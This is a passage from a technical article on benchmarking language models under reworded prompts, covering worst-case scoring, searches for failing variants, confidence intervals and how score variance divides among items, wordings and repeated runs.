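Adding another wording can lower an item's minimum score but never raise it. Suppose a model fails 5% of all the reasonable wordings of each item, always the same ones, and solves the rest every time. The chance that a random sample includes at least one wording it fails is 19% for four wordings, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. On a benchmark of such items, the same model would get a worst-case score of about 81% with four wordings, 60% with ten and 8% with fifty. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of wordings, made in the same way.

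Cao and colleagues judged ten paraphrases enough to show reliably how much a model's results vary. Ten may be enough to estimate the standard deviation, which stabilizes as the number of wordings grows, but it can't be enough in general to find the minimum score, because a sample of ten will often miss a rare bad wording.

Yao and colleagues' formula makes all-correct rates comparable between studies that used different numbers of renderings. If a model answered each of n randomly drawn renderings once and got c right, the formula estimates how often it would get all of a smaller sample of k right. A study with ten renderings can therefore also report an all-correct rate for four, for comparison with a study that used only four.

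Cao and colleagues' results suggest that an evaluator can't save money by finding the worst wording of each item with one model and reusing it for others. The three Llama models they tested shared a worst wording on 2% of requests, and the two Gemma models on 13%. If each model's worst wording were picked at random from the eleven wordings, the figures would be about 1% and 9%. Either models from the same family have different weaknesses, or many of the apparent worst wordings scored lowest by chance.

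### Sampling renderings and searching for bad ones

Testing a model on a random sample of rewordings estimates how well it does on rewordings of that kind. To estimate how badly it can do on any permitted rewording, an evaluator can search for ones it fails. The result depends on the search effort as well as the model, since a longer search may find rewordings on which the model does worse.

*LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on symbolic templates, including 100 from GSM-Symbolic. In one template, a person can peel a certain number of shrimps or onions a minute and sauté them in batches, and the model must work out how long a given quantity will take. The person's name, the food and all the numbers can change.

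The search needs a measure of how hard a version is for a particular model. Mondorf and colleagues collected 200 of the model's responses to versions of the same problem that it had solved. For each response, they averaged the numbers that represent its tokens inside one of the model's layers, which gives a vector H. They summarised the 200 vectors by their average μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the vectors spread out around μ. The difficulty of a new version is then the distance of its response from the successful ones:

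$$d = (H-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(H-\mu)$$

A large distance means the model is writing something unlike its usual correct solutions. In 80% of comparisons between a GSM-Symbolic version that Llama 3.1 8B failed and one it solved, the failed version had the larger distance, where guessing would give 50%. Measures that used only the text of the question were little better than guessing, which fits what Cao and colleagues found when they tried to predict bad wordings from the prompt alone.

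Starting from one version, the search changes one slot at a time, such as the name or a number. For each version it is keeping, it screens the candidates with a measure that is computed from the question and takes little compute, then has the model answer up to 16 of them. Some candidates are random so that the search doesn't get stuck. It then keeps the 16 versions with the largest distances so far. The search runs for 15 rounds, testing up to 3,840 versions of each problem. After six rounds, Llama 3.1 8B got none of the kept versions right on the median template.

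The researchers then compared accuracy on all the versions the search tried with accuracy on an equal number of random versions. Relative to the original GSM8K problems, Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy fell by 17.6% on the searched versions and 9.7% on the random ones. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the drops were 9.0% and 2.2%. Llama 3.1 70B was the steadiest, with a drop of 2.3% on the searched versions. All the models date from 2024.

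The search could change the numbers as well as the names, so these drops don't measure sensitivity to wording. Some of the versions it found may need harder arithmetic. Mondorf and colleagues read some of the responses and found that those to versions of medium difficulty typically contained small arithmetic errors, which is consistent with this explanation. Fixing the numbers and letting the search change only the other slots would show how much of the drop remains.

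Searching also makes models harder to compare, because each model gets its own set of difficult versions. Giving each model's search the same number of steps is only roughly fair, since the difficulty measure may work better for one model than for another. A search for failures will also tend to find any faulty versions in the set, because even a perfect model fails those. Someone therefore needs to check the versions a search returns, not just a random sample of the whole set.

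### Estimating scores over many templates cheaply

Testing every template on every item takes a lot of compute. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so 100 templates would require 1.4 million answers per model. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes PromptEval, a method that runs a small fraction of these combinations and predicts the results for the rest.

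PromptEval first picks which combinations to run, keeping the number of tests about equal for every template and for every item. It then fits an item response model to the results, as Choi and colleagues did for judging models. In its simplest form, each template r has a quality θ and each item i has a difficulty β, and the chance of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_r-\beta_i)}}$$

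If a template does well on items that most other templates fail, its θ goes up. Finally, PromptEval estimates each template's accuracy by combining observed results with predictions for the untested items. Suppose an evaluator ran a template on 10 of 100 items and got 8 right, and the formula predicts 70% accuracy on the other 90, or 63 correct answers. The estimated accuracy is (8 + 63)/100, or 71%.

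Sorting these estimates gives the distribution of accuracy over templates. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest the 5% quantile as a measure of what a user with no skill at writing prompts would get. On MMLU, they could accurately estimate quantiles over 100 templates with as many answers as it takes to test two templates in full. The median took the fewest answers to estimate, and quantiles near the extremes took more. Versions of the method that also use features of the template, such as its punctuation or a numerical summary of its text, usually did better.

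The method estimates the accuracy of whole templates, so it can replace the worst-template score but not the worst-rendering score. The simplest form of the formula assumes that a better template makes every item easier. Model C violates this assumption because it fails a different set of ten items in each rendering. All four renderings have the same accuracy, so they would get the same θ, and the formula would give each of the 40 unstable items a 75% chance of success in every rendering. A worst-rendering score computed from those predictions would be 90%, but the true score is 60%. An evaluator still has to run the items to find which ones the model fails under a particular wording.

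### What to report

A report of a worst-case score should first say which of the scores it is, since model A could truthfully be reported at 90% or 65.6%. It should also describe the set of renderings, including who or what wrote them, how people checked them, and whether the evaluator sampled them or searched for bad ones. It should give K, the number of runs per rendering and the temperature. If the score uses a minimum, the report should say whether the evaluator used the same runs to choose the worst rendering and to score it. It should also describe the answer checker, because one wrongly marked rendering can lower an item's minimum.

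The score also needs a confidence interval that groups the versions of each item into a cluster. Answers to different versions of the same item tend to be right or wrong together, so they carry less information than answers to different items. Miller shows the effect on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, but clustering them by problem gave 1.62.

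The simplest way to cluster is to reduce each item to one number $s_i$ (its mean, its minimum, or 1 if every answer was right and 0 otherwise) and compute

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2}{N(N-1)}}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average over the items. The 95% interval is $\bar{s}$ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Ten runs of model B on four renderings of 100 items produce 4,000 answers, and an interval that treated them as independent would be 90% plus or minus 0.9 points. Clustering by item gives plus or minus 5.9, because B's 40 answers to an item are always the same and count as one. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, computes such intervals directly from a table of results by item.

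Even this formula can fail when there are few items. If a model gets all of 20 items right in every rendering, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends against intervals of this type for fewer than a few hundred items. For an all-correct rate, an evaluator can use the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, which here runs from 84% to 100%.

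## What worst-case tests have found

In 2024, Cao and colleagues presented RobustAlpacaEval, the first benchmark built around the worst wording of each request. All seven models they tested are now obsolete, so the scores don't describe current models. They also tried to predict which wordings would lead to low scores and to make models less sensitive to them.

### Best and worst wordings in RobustAlpacaEval

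The requests come from a condensed version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests to chatbots. One asks for a week's exercise plan with a rest day, in at most 160 characters a day. Its paraphrases ask for a "workout plan" or an "exercise schedule" and put the conditions in a different order. The wordings differ so much that changing one 20-word version into another would typically take about 14 single-word edits.

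Each score is the chance that a model's answer beats one from GPT-4 Turbo, which also acted as the judge, so 50% means the two are equally good. The "best" column takes each request's highest score across its eleven wordings and averages these over all requests. The "worst" column does the same with the lowest scores.

| Model | Original wording | Average | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-2B | 16.3% | 15.3% | 4.4% | 36.6% |
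| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 17.5% | 20.0% | 5.4% | 39.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6% | 21.8% | 4.2% | 45.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 25.6% | 19.5% | 5.4% | 43.5% |
| Llama-2-13B | 27.5% | 24.0% | 4.8% | 52.1% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 29.6% | 31.0% | 8.7% | 62.4% |
| Llama-2-70B | 32.2% | 29.2% | 9.4% | 54.9% |

The gap between the best and worst scores ranges from 32 points for the smaller Gemma model to 54 for the larger one. Random noise in the answers and verdicts accounts for some of the gap, and running each wording several times would have shown how much.

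The models also rank differently by worst-case score than by average score. Mistral-7B is fourth by average score but last by worst-case score. However, the bottom five worst-case scores are within about 1.2 points of each other, so their order means little.

Cao and colleagues conclude that larger models are no more robust, since the standard deviation across wordings was 13.3 points for the smallest Llama-2 and 15.6 for the largest. However, if a model rarely beats GPT-4, its score has less room to vary, so this measure makes small models look steadier than they are. The worst score as a share of the average shows no clear trend with size. It was 28% for Llama-2-7B, 20% for the 13B model and 32% for the 70B model.

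### Predicting and repairing bad wordings

If some paraphrases were bad for every model, the wordings of a request should rank in a similar order across models. Cao and colleagues measured this agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. They found 0.55 for the two Gemma models and 0.24 for all seven models, and concluded that rankings agree moderately within a model family.

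But W depends on the number of models. If k models rank the wordings at random, W averages 1/k, so two models score 0.5 by chance alone. The average rank correlation between pairs of models corrects for this:

$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{kW-1}{k-1}$$

| Models compared | k | W | W by chance | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma family | 2 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2 family | 3 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
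| Llama, Gemma and Mistral at 7B | 3 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| All models | 7 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

Agreement between models on which wording was worst was weak in every comparison, and barely higher within model families. This supports the paper's broader conclusion that nobody can identify the worst wording without reference to a particular model.

Access to the model also gave little help in predicting which wording would work better. Among the Llama models, the probability a model assigned to a prompt correlated positively with its performance about as often as negatively, contrary to an earlier proposal that models do better on more probable prompts. A small network trained on Llama-2-7B's internal states was near chance at telling which of two wordings would produce the better answer. Cao and colleagues also asked the models which of two wordings would let them answer better. Llama-2-70B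 picked correctly 53% of the time, or 59% when the choice was between its best and worst wordings, and the other models were close to 50%.

Luck may explain some of these failures. Running the same wordings again would have tested this, because a wording that really lowers a model's score should lower it again.

Cao and colleagues then tried three remedies on the Llama-2 models. One, having a model rewrite the prompt in its preferred wording, made performance much worse, cutting the 70B model's average from 29.2% to 15.7% and its worst score from 9.4% to 1.0%. Another, called distillation, trained the models to respond alike to paraphrases. It reduced the variation slightly but also lowered all three models' averages. The worst score rose by 1.2 points for the 13B model and fell by about 1.5 points for the other two.

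The third remedy, voting, averages the model's next-token probabilities across all eleven wordings at each step, producing a single answer for the whole group. The 70B model's worst score rose from 9.4% to 31.4%, which makes voting look far more successful than the other remedies, but with only one answer the worst score has to equal the best. It is fairer to compare voting's score with the old average across wordings. Voting scored 2.8 points higher than that average for the 7B model and 2.2 points higher for the 70B model, but 6.7 points lower for the 13B model.

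Voting also multiplies the computation needed for each answer. A real user sends only one wording, so a model would first have to write the other ten. Two users who started from different wordings would get different sets of paraphrases, so the answers would again depend partly on the original wording.

### Simple tasks, sixteen times

Google DeepMind released a much stricter test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), on 24 November 2026. It gives 18 models from leading companies 544 elementary prompts, grouped into 136 families of four related tasks. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word. Another shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

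The main score, *family pass^4*, extends Yao and colleagues' pass^k from single prompts to families. A model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on each of four attempts, which takes 16 correct answers. If p(f,v) is its chance of answering prompt v of family f correctly on one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the score is

$$\text{family pass\^{}4} = \frac{1}{136}\sum_{f=1}^{136}\;\prod_{v=1}^{4} p(f,v)^4$$

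The results confirm that a family needs more than one correct answer to each prompt to count as correct. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, so each had an error rate of at most 4.5% before rounding. If each of a family's four prompts were attempted only once, at most 4 × 4.5% = 18% of families could contain an error, and all five models would score at least 82%, but one scored 80.5%.

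The top five models averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, and the best scored 92.4%. All five scored 100% on family pass@4, the corresponding measure of a model's best result in four attempts. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the Family Reliability Gap. It ranges from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across the 18 models. The twelve models in the paper's main chart all score at least 98.5% on family pass@4, so for them the gap gives almost no information beyond the family pass^4 score.

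A requirement of 16 correct answers is hard to meet even with a low error rate. If errors were independent and equally likely on every prompt, the scores would be:

| Accuracy on one attempt | Chance of 16 correct answers |
|---|---|
| 98% | 72% |
| 97% | 61% |
| 96% | 52% |
| 90% | 19% |

The top five did much better than this, so their errors must be concentrated in a minority of families. Suppose a model gets 97% of attempts right and all its errors fall in 14.2% of families, the average share that the top five failed. It would get about 21% of its answers in those families wrong, or three to four of every 16.

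The top models are more dependable on most of these tasks than their single-attempt accuracy suggests, and much less dependable on a few. A model might fail those few families because it always gets one of the four prompts wrong, or because it makes occasional errors on all of them. The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but comparing family pass^4 with pass^4 on single prompts, which Kelly and colleagues also measured, would help.

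The test provides limited evidence about wording because the four prompts in a family are close variants rather than four wordings of one question, so one may be harder than the others. Most of the errors also have little to do with language. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that images appear in 79 of the 136 families and that mistakes in visual perception account for 73% of wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths make up 31% of wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

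The scores also don't estimate how often models fail on ordinary simple questions, because of how the tasks were chosen. Each family of tasks grew out of a seed prompt, and Kelly and colleagues kept a seed only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. The five models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd.

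The filter also kept some seeds that models failed only by chance. If all five models had a 97% chance of solving a seed on each attempt, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one failure in the 20 attempts. The filter may also put Google and Anthropic at a disadvantage. Each had two models on the panel while OpenAI had only one, so more of the remaining seeds may be ones that Google's and Anthropic's models tend to fail.

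Google keeps 432 of the prompts private so that companies can't train on them. The confidence intervals come from resampling whole families, which keeps related answers together. With only 136 families, a score near 86% has a margin of error of roughly six points either way.

### One problem in three pictures

A smaller test comes closer to measuring the effect of presentation. In *ComplexityWorld*, Pan, Li and Tang (2026) gave models puzzles as images. In one, the model must colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. A program generates each problem and checks the answer, accepting any valid solution.

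Pan and colleagues drew 60 of these problems in three forms each, keeping the underlying structure the same. The map-colouring problem appears as a map of territories (form A), a network of interfering points, such as radio stations (form B), and a grid showing which pairs are neighbours (form C). The table also gives the share of problems that a model would solve in all three forms if success in each form were independent of the others.

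| System | A | B | C | All three | All three if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 56.7% | 60.0% | 95.0% | 41.7% | 32.3% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 38.3% | 33.3% | 63.3% | 15.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the Codex agent | 96.7% | 95.0% | 100% | 91.7% | 91.9% |

The high scores on form C are unsurprising because this form usually lists the relations in a table, so the model doesn't have to work them out from a drawing.

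Forms A and B make a better comparison. Qwen solved 34 of the 60 problems in form A and 36 in form B, but its results differed on at least 14 problems. It solved 25 problems in all three forms and failed only three in form C, so it can have solved at most 28 in both A and B. It therefore solved at least six problems in A but not B, and at least eight in B but not A.

The Codex agent, which can use tools and take several steps, failed twice on A, three times on B and never on C. The five failures were on different problems, so it solved every problem in at least two of the three forms.

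Pan and colleagues scored one answer per picture, so some of these changes are probably sampling noise. The pictures also differ in layout, icons, wording and setting all at once, so it is impossible to tell what caused the rest. The 60 problems come from only six puzzle types.

### Irrelevant text and the worst-hit questions

*The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence that steady averages can hide unstable answers. The researchers generated ten texts of random pseudo-words, each about 10,000 tokens long, and put them before up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks, leaving the questions themselves unchanged. The added text contains no information about the answer, so a perfectly robust model would do equally well with and without it.

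Each model answered every question 20 times without the text and 20 times with it, twice for each of the ten texts. For question i, let Δᵢ be the success rate with the text minus the success rate without it. The study's *instability* score is the average size of this change, whichever direction it takes:

$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |\Delta_i|$$

*Worst-tail degradation* is the average drop among the 10% of questions that the text harmed most.

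Both scores would be above zero even if the text had no effect. A model with a steady 80% success rate on a question would show an average change of about ten points between two sets of 20 answers by chance. To correct for this noise, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly drew both sets from the answers given without the text, calculated the two scores and subtracted the results from the observed scores. They also analyzed the worst tail a second way, using one set of answers to select the questions and another to measure the drop.

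Here are the corrected results for six of the eight models on MMLU-Pro:

| Model | Accuracy without text | Change in average | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
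| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's success rate fell by about 20 points on the worst-hit tenth of the questions, but its average didn't change because gains on other questions made up for the losses. GPT-5.4 and Mistral Large 3 lost roughly two and a half times as much as they gained. Some averages changed noticeably on other benchmarks. Gemini's rose 8.5 points on GPQA, and DeepSeek's fell 5.9 points on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions.

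As in RobustAlpacaEval, different models had trouble with different questions. The correlation between two models' changes on MMLU-Pro averaged 0.00. A model's results tended to change more on questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong without the text, but this uncertainty didn't predict whether they would get better or worse.

Users don't type 10,000 tokens of gibberish before a question, but ten tokens were enough to produce some instability. Random web pages and earlier questions and answers from the same benchmark also affected GPT-5.4, and these resemble what a model sees in a web search or a long conversation.

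More importantly, the models in the table did little or no reasoning. When GPT-4.1 wrote out a chain of thought, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. A low level of reasoning also made GPT-5.4 considerably more stable. Raising the effort from medium to high did not further reduce worst-tail degradation for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. At high effort, GPT-5.4 made few new calculation errors, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

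Training that makes a model a better assistant may make it less stable. After its final training, the open model Qwen3.5-9B was only slightly more accurate on MMLU, up from 72.5% to 73.8%, but its worst-tail degradation had grown from 13.7 points to 21.3. The pattern was similar for Gemma 4 12B, although its accuracy rose by 20 points, so its score had more room to fall.

### When the worst case is the right target

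Cao and colleagues argue for scoring the lower bound because chatbot users can't tell which wordings a model handles badly, and in their experiments the models could barely identify them either. But that ignorance alone is a reason to score the mean. Someone who can't recognise a bad wording in advance is no more likely to use it than anyone else, so their chance of a good answer is the mean success rate over the wordings that people use.

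The argument for worst-case scoring is stronger when the same people always use the wording that a model handles badly. If a model misreads questions written in one dialect, an average over all users hides the problem from everyone except that dialect's speakers. The appropriate score is then the lowest of the averages for each dialect. Taking the lowest score on each question would mix dialects, and the result would not describe any real group of users.

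The case for worst-case scoring is strongest when someone chooses the wording to cause a failure. An attacker who wants a model to break a safety rule needs only one phrasing that works and can try as many as time allows. The model's developer can learn very little about that risk from the average score over ordinary phrasings.

Automated work is another reason to look beyond the mean score. Kelly and colleagues point out that many companies can use a model for a critical task only if they are confident it will succeed every time. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time, with independent errors, has less than a 50% chance of completing 23 steps correctly. Zhang and colleagues add that one changed answer can trigger an irreversible action.

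This supports measuring the chance that every run succeeds (pass^k), which is not quite the same as measuring the score on the worst wording. If an automated system always sends its requests in one fixed form, the developer needs to know how reliable the model is with that form, and its results with other forms are irrelevant. If the system can check its own work and try again, as many programming agents can, even pass^k is too strict.

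The main objection to a minimum is that it depends on an arbitrary set of wordings. Cao and colleagues calculated what Llama-2-70B's worst score would have been with fewer of them:

| Wordings per request | Worst score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2% |
| 2 | 21.0% |
| 4 | 15.4% |
| 8 | 11.2% |
| 10 | 9.9% |
| 11 | 9.4% |

The paper describes the score as levelling off, but the eleventh wording still lowered it by about half a point, and a twelfth would probably lower it again, so 9.4% shouldn't be treated as the model's lower bound. Worst-case scores can still be used to compare models tested on the same wordings, just as other benchmarks compare models on an arbitrary set of questions.

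A minimum also doesn't reflect how common each wording is. Suppose a model answers correctly 95% of the time in nine common wordings and 10% of the time in a tenth, which one user in a thousand would choose. Its worst-rendering score is 10%, but users get a correct answer 94.9% of the time. Rare failures still add up, since a thousandth of ten million questions a day is 10,000 questions, so there is good reason to count them in proportion to how often they occur. An evaluator who knew how often people used each wording could weight the scores accordingly. Without that information, the average over the worst tenth of wordings is a reasonable compromise, because no single odd phrasing can determine the score if that tenth includes enough wordings.

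A long enough search will find a failure for almost any model. In Mondorf and colleagues' search over names and numbers, a small Llama model's accuracy on a typical problem fell to zero on the versions the search kept. If every model can reach zero, the minimum no longer distinguishes between them. The best solution is to measure the search itself, for example by counting the rewordings needed to make a model fail, since a model that fails after ten attempts is easier to break than one that fails after 10,000.

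Humanity's First Exam comes with a public competition, as Kelly (2026) announced in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. Rojas reports that the competition offers $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that current models get wrong, and that the winning entries should help shape future versions of the exam. Scores on a version built that way will depend on how many people searched for such questions and how hard they searched, so a lower score than this year's won't show that models have become less reliable.

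## Chain-of-thought variance compared with gaps between models

The phrase "chain-of-thought variance" can mean three things. If a model answers the story version of the bus problem ten times, writing a chain of thought each time, and gets eight right, the variation among those ten answers is sampling noise. If the same model solves the table version only five times in ten, and the gap would persist over many more runs, the fall from 80% to 50% is rendering variance. The third kind comes from changes to the template, which includes the instruction on how to answer. If an evaluator replaces "Think step by step" with "Reply with a number only", the score may change because the model now reasons less.

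Any of these can be larger or smaller than the gap between two models, depending on how many questions and runs there are and whether a change affects both models in the same way.

### The variance identity

Pick an item at random, then one of its renderings, and run the model once. Let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With p(i,r) as the model's chance of solving item i in rendering r, and $\bar p_i$ as the average of those chances over the item's renderings, the variance of Y has three parts:

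$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_i(\bar p_i)}_{\text{items}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{E}_i\bigl[\operatorname{Var}_r\,p(i,r)\bigr]}_{\text{renderings}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{E}_{i,r}\bigl[p(i,r)(1-p(i,r))\bigr]}_{\text{repeated runs}}$$

To derive this, Romanou and colleagues first separate the variation between runs of the same prompt from all other variation. They then split the rest into differences between items and differences between renderings of one item.

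For the bus problem alone, with success rates of 80% and 50%, the rendering term is 0.15², or 0.0225. The term for repeated runs is the average of 0.8 × 0.2 and 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.205. Rewording lowered the model's success rate by 30 points but accounts for about a tenth of the variance, so wording can have a large effect even when its share of the variance is small.

The three models from the worst-case calculations, which all average 90%, divide their variance in completely different ways:

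| Model | Items | Renderings | Repeated runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (90% chance on everything) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| B (always fails the same ten items) | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| C (fails 40 items in one wording each) | 0.015 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.09 |

The totals match because the variance of a right-or-wrong mark depends only on its average.

An evaluator usually wants to know how far the benchmark score could be off. With N items, R independently written renderings of each and K runs per rendering, the variance of the score is

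$$\frac{V_{\text{items}}}{N} + \frac{V_{\text{renderings}}}{NR} + \frac{V_{\text{runs}}}{NRK}$$

Extra runs reduce only the last term, while extra renderings reduce the last two. But this formula assumes that rewording helps on some items and hurts on others. A template shared by all items can raise or lower the whole score, and adding items to the benchmark doesn't average that shift away.

### Repeated runs and the choice of questions

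In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured how much of the uncertainty in comparisons between models comes from repeated runs and how much from the choice of questions. Each question had one wording, so if a wording made a question harder for a model, that counted as part of the question's difficulty.

HumanEval, with 164 programming problems, shows how much the method of comparison matters. If a model solves half the problems, the standard error of its score is √(0.25/164), or about 4 points. For the difference between two such models, an unpaired comparison multiplies this by √2. Multiplying again by 1.96 gives the smallest difference that would be significant at the usual 5% level, about 11 points. Wang gives these figures for four methods:

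| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing two models' results on the same problems removes most of the variance from the choice of problems. Averaging each model's results over many runs removes the variance between runs. Either method alone cuts the total variance roughly in half. Using both leaves only the variance that arises because different problems are hard for different models.

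Those differences tend to be small. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that noise from sampling answers usually exceeded noise from the choice of questions in paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems with about 1,000 answers per problem from each model, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from sampling. For two models trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, the ratio was about a sixth. Wang attributes this to language models learning from similar data by similar methods, so that the same questions are hard for models with similar scores.

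Changing the temperature can reverse this result. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, sampling noise was larger at temperature 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, but the total stayed about the same. Lowering the temperature therefore made the runs agree more without making the comparison more certain, as Miller warned.

Wang also gives a rule of thumb for paired comparisons with one run per question. The standard error of the difference is about

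$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

where p is the models' accuracy. For two models that score about 80%, this gives:

| Benchmark | Questions | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| One year of AIME | 30 | 14 points |
| HumanEval | 164 | 6 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 3.5 points |
| MATH | 5,000 | 1.1 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0.7 points |

(The rule works less well on multiple-choice tests when models are close to guessing.)

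Leading models are often only a few points apart. On MMLU-Pro, five of the models in the irrelevant-text experiment scored within 4 points of each other without the added text, and the five best models on Humanity's Last Exam were within 3 points on single attempts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, considers GPQA clearly saturated, which leaves little room for gaps between models. One run on MMLU-Pro can detect a two-point gap, but one run on AIME can only detect much larger gaps.

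### Thirty AIME problems

If a model solves half of the 30 problems in one year's AIME, its score has a standard error of √(0.25/30), or about 9 points. This error comes partly from randomness in the model's answers and partly from which problems the competition happened to set. Separating the two requires knowing how the model's success rate varies between problems. In Wang's statistical model of typical benchmarks, many problems are nearly always solved or nearly always failed, and each source contributes half the variance. The score would then have a standard deviation of about 6.5 points between runs on the same 30 problems.

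Measurements roughly agree with this. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models with 20 random seeds each and found that scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15%. If that is the gap between the best and worst of 20 runs, the standard deviation was about 4 points. The paper also notes that one more correct answer raises the score by about 3 points, so if two models' scores on a single run differ, they differ by at least that much.

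Averaging eight runs should cut a standard deviation of 6.5 points to about 2.3. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the average of eight runs on AIME 2024 ranged from 42.9% to 47.5% for the small Qwen3-1.7B, depending on the seed, and from 67.9% to 71.7% for OLMo-3-7B-Think. On HMMT, another competition, Qwen3-1.7B ranged from 20.4% to 27.1%. Each model's average over three years of AIME and HMMT together varied by only 1.3 points. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) includes a warning that even two sets of five runs on AIME 2025 can lead to different impressions of the same model.

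*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides models' errors into a consistent part, which recurs on every run, and a random part. The random share grew as models spent longer reasoning and taking actions. Larger models had a larger random share in some experiments and a smaller one in others. A larger random share doesn't necessarily mean a noisier score. If longer reasoning eliminates most of the consistent errors, a model can become more accurate and steadier even as a larger share of its remaining errors is random.

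### Prompts compared with random seeds

*SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of wording with sampling noise. It tested nine open models with ten prompts, apparently using greedy decoding, and then with one fixed prompt and five random seeds at temperature 0.7. The ten prompts varied the instructions and the position of the question, but not the question's text.

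One prompt, which began "You must reply with only a single letter", lowered every model's score on MMLU-Pro far more than the others did. Nalbandyan and colleagues call the drop a curious phenomenon. It probably happened because this prompt discourages the model from reasoning before it answers, while several others tell it to think step by step. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst scores for four of the models. The second column of figures comes from the paper's pooled results, which omit the single-letter prompt.

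| Model | MMLU-Pro, ten prompts | Without the single-letter prompt | MMLU-Pro, five seeds | MATH, ten prompts | MATH, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 123B | 18.6 | 9.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5 | 4.7 | 1.5 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 10.2 | 7.0 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 9.5 | 4.3 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

If prompts and seeds caused equal variation, ten prompts would produce a range only about a third wider than five seeds would. On MMLU-Pro, changing the prompt clearly mattered more than changing the seed. On MATH the difference was smaller, and for Mistral Nemo 12B, which is not in the table, the seeds produced a slightly wider range than the prompts (3.4 points against 3.2).

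The choice of prompt also changed how the models ranked. Mistral Large averaged 1.5 points higher than Qwen-2 72B on MMLU-Pro across all ten prompts, but scored 2.6 points lower with the single-letter prompt.

Individual answers give a different picture from the averages. Nalbandyan and colleagues took every pair of answers that a model gave to the same question and counted how many pairs matched. On MATH, Mistral Large's answers matched 70% of the time across prompts and 69% across seeds. For Llama 3.1 70B the figures were both about 65%. Changing the prompt therefore altered no more answers than running the same prompt again at temperature 0.7. The difference is that a new prompt can push many answers in the same direction, while changes between seeds mostly cancel out. (Qwen-2 7B was an exception on MMLU-Pro, where its answers matched 92.5% of the time across seeds and only 49% across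 prompts.)

### Reasoning instructions

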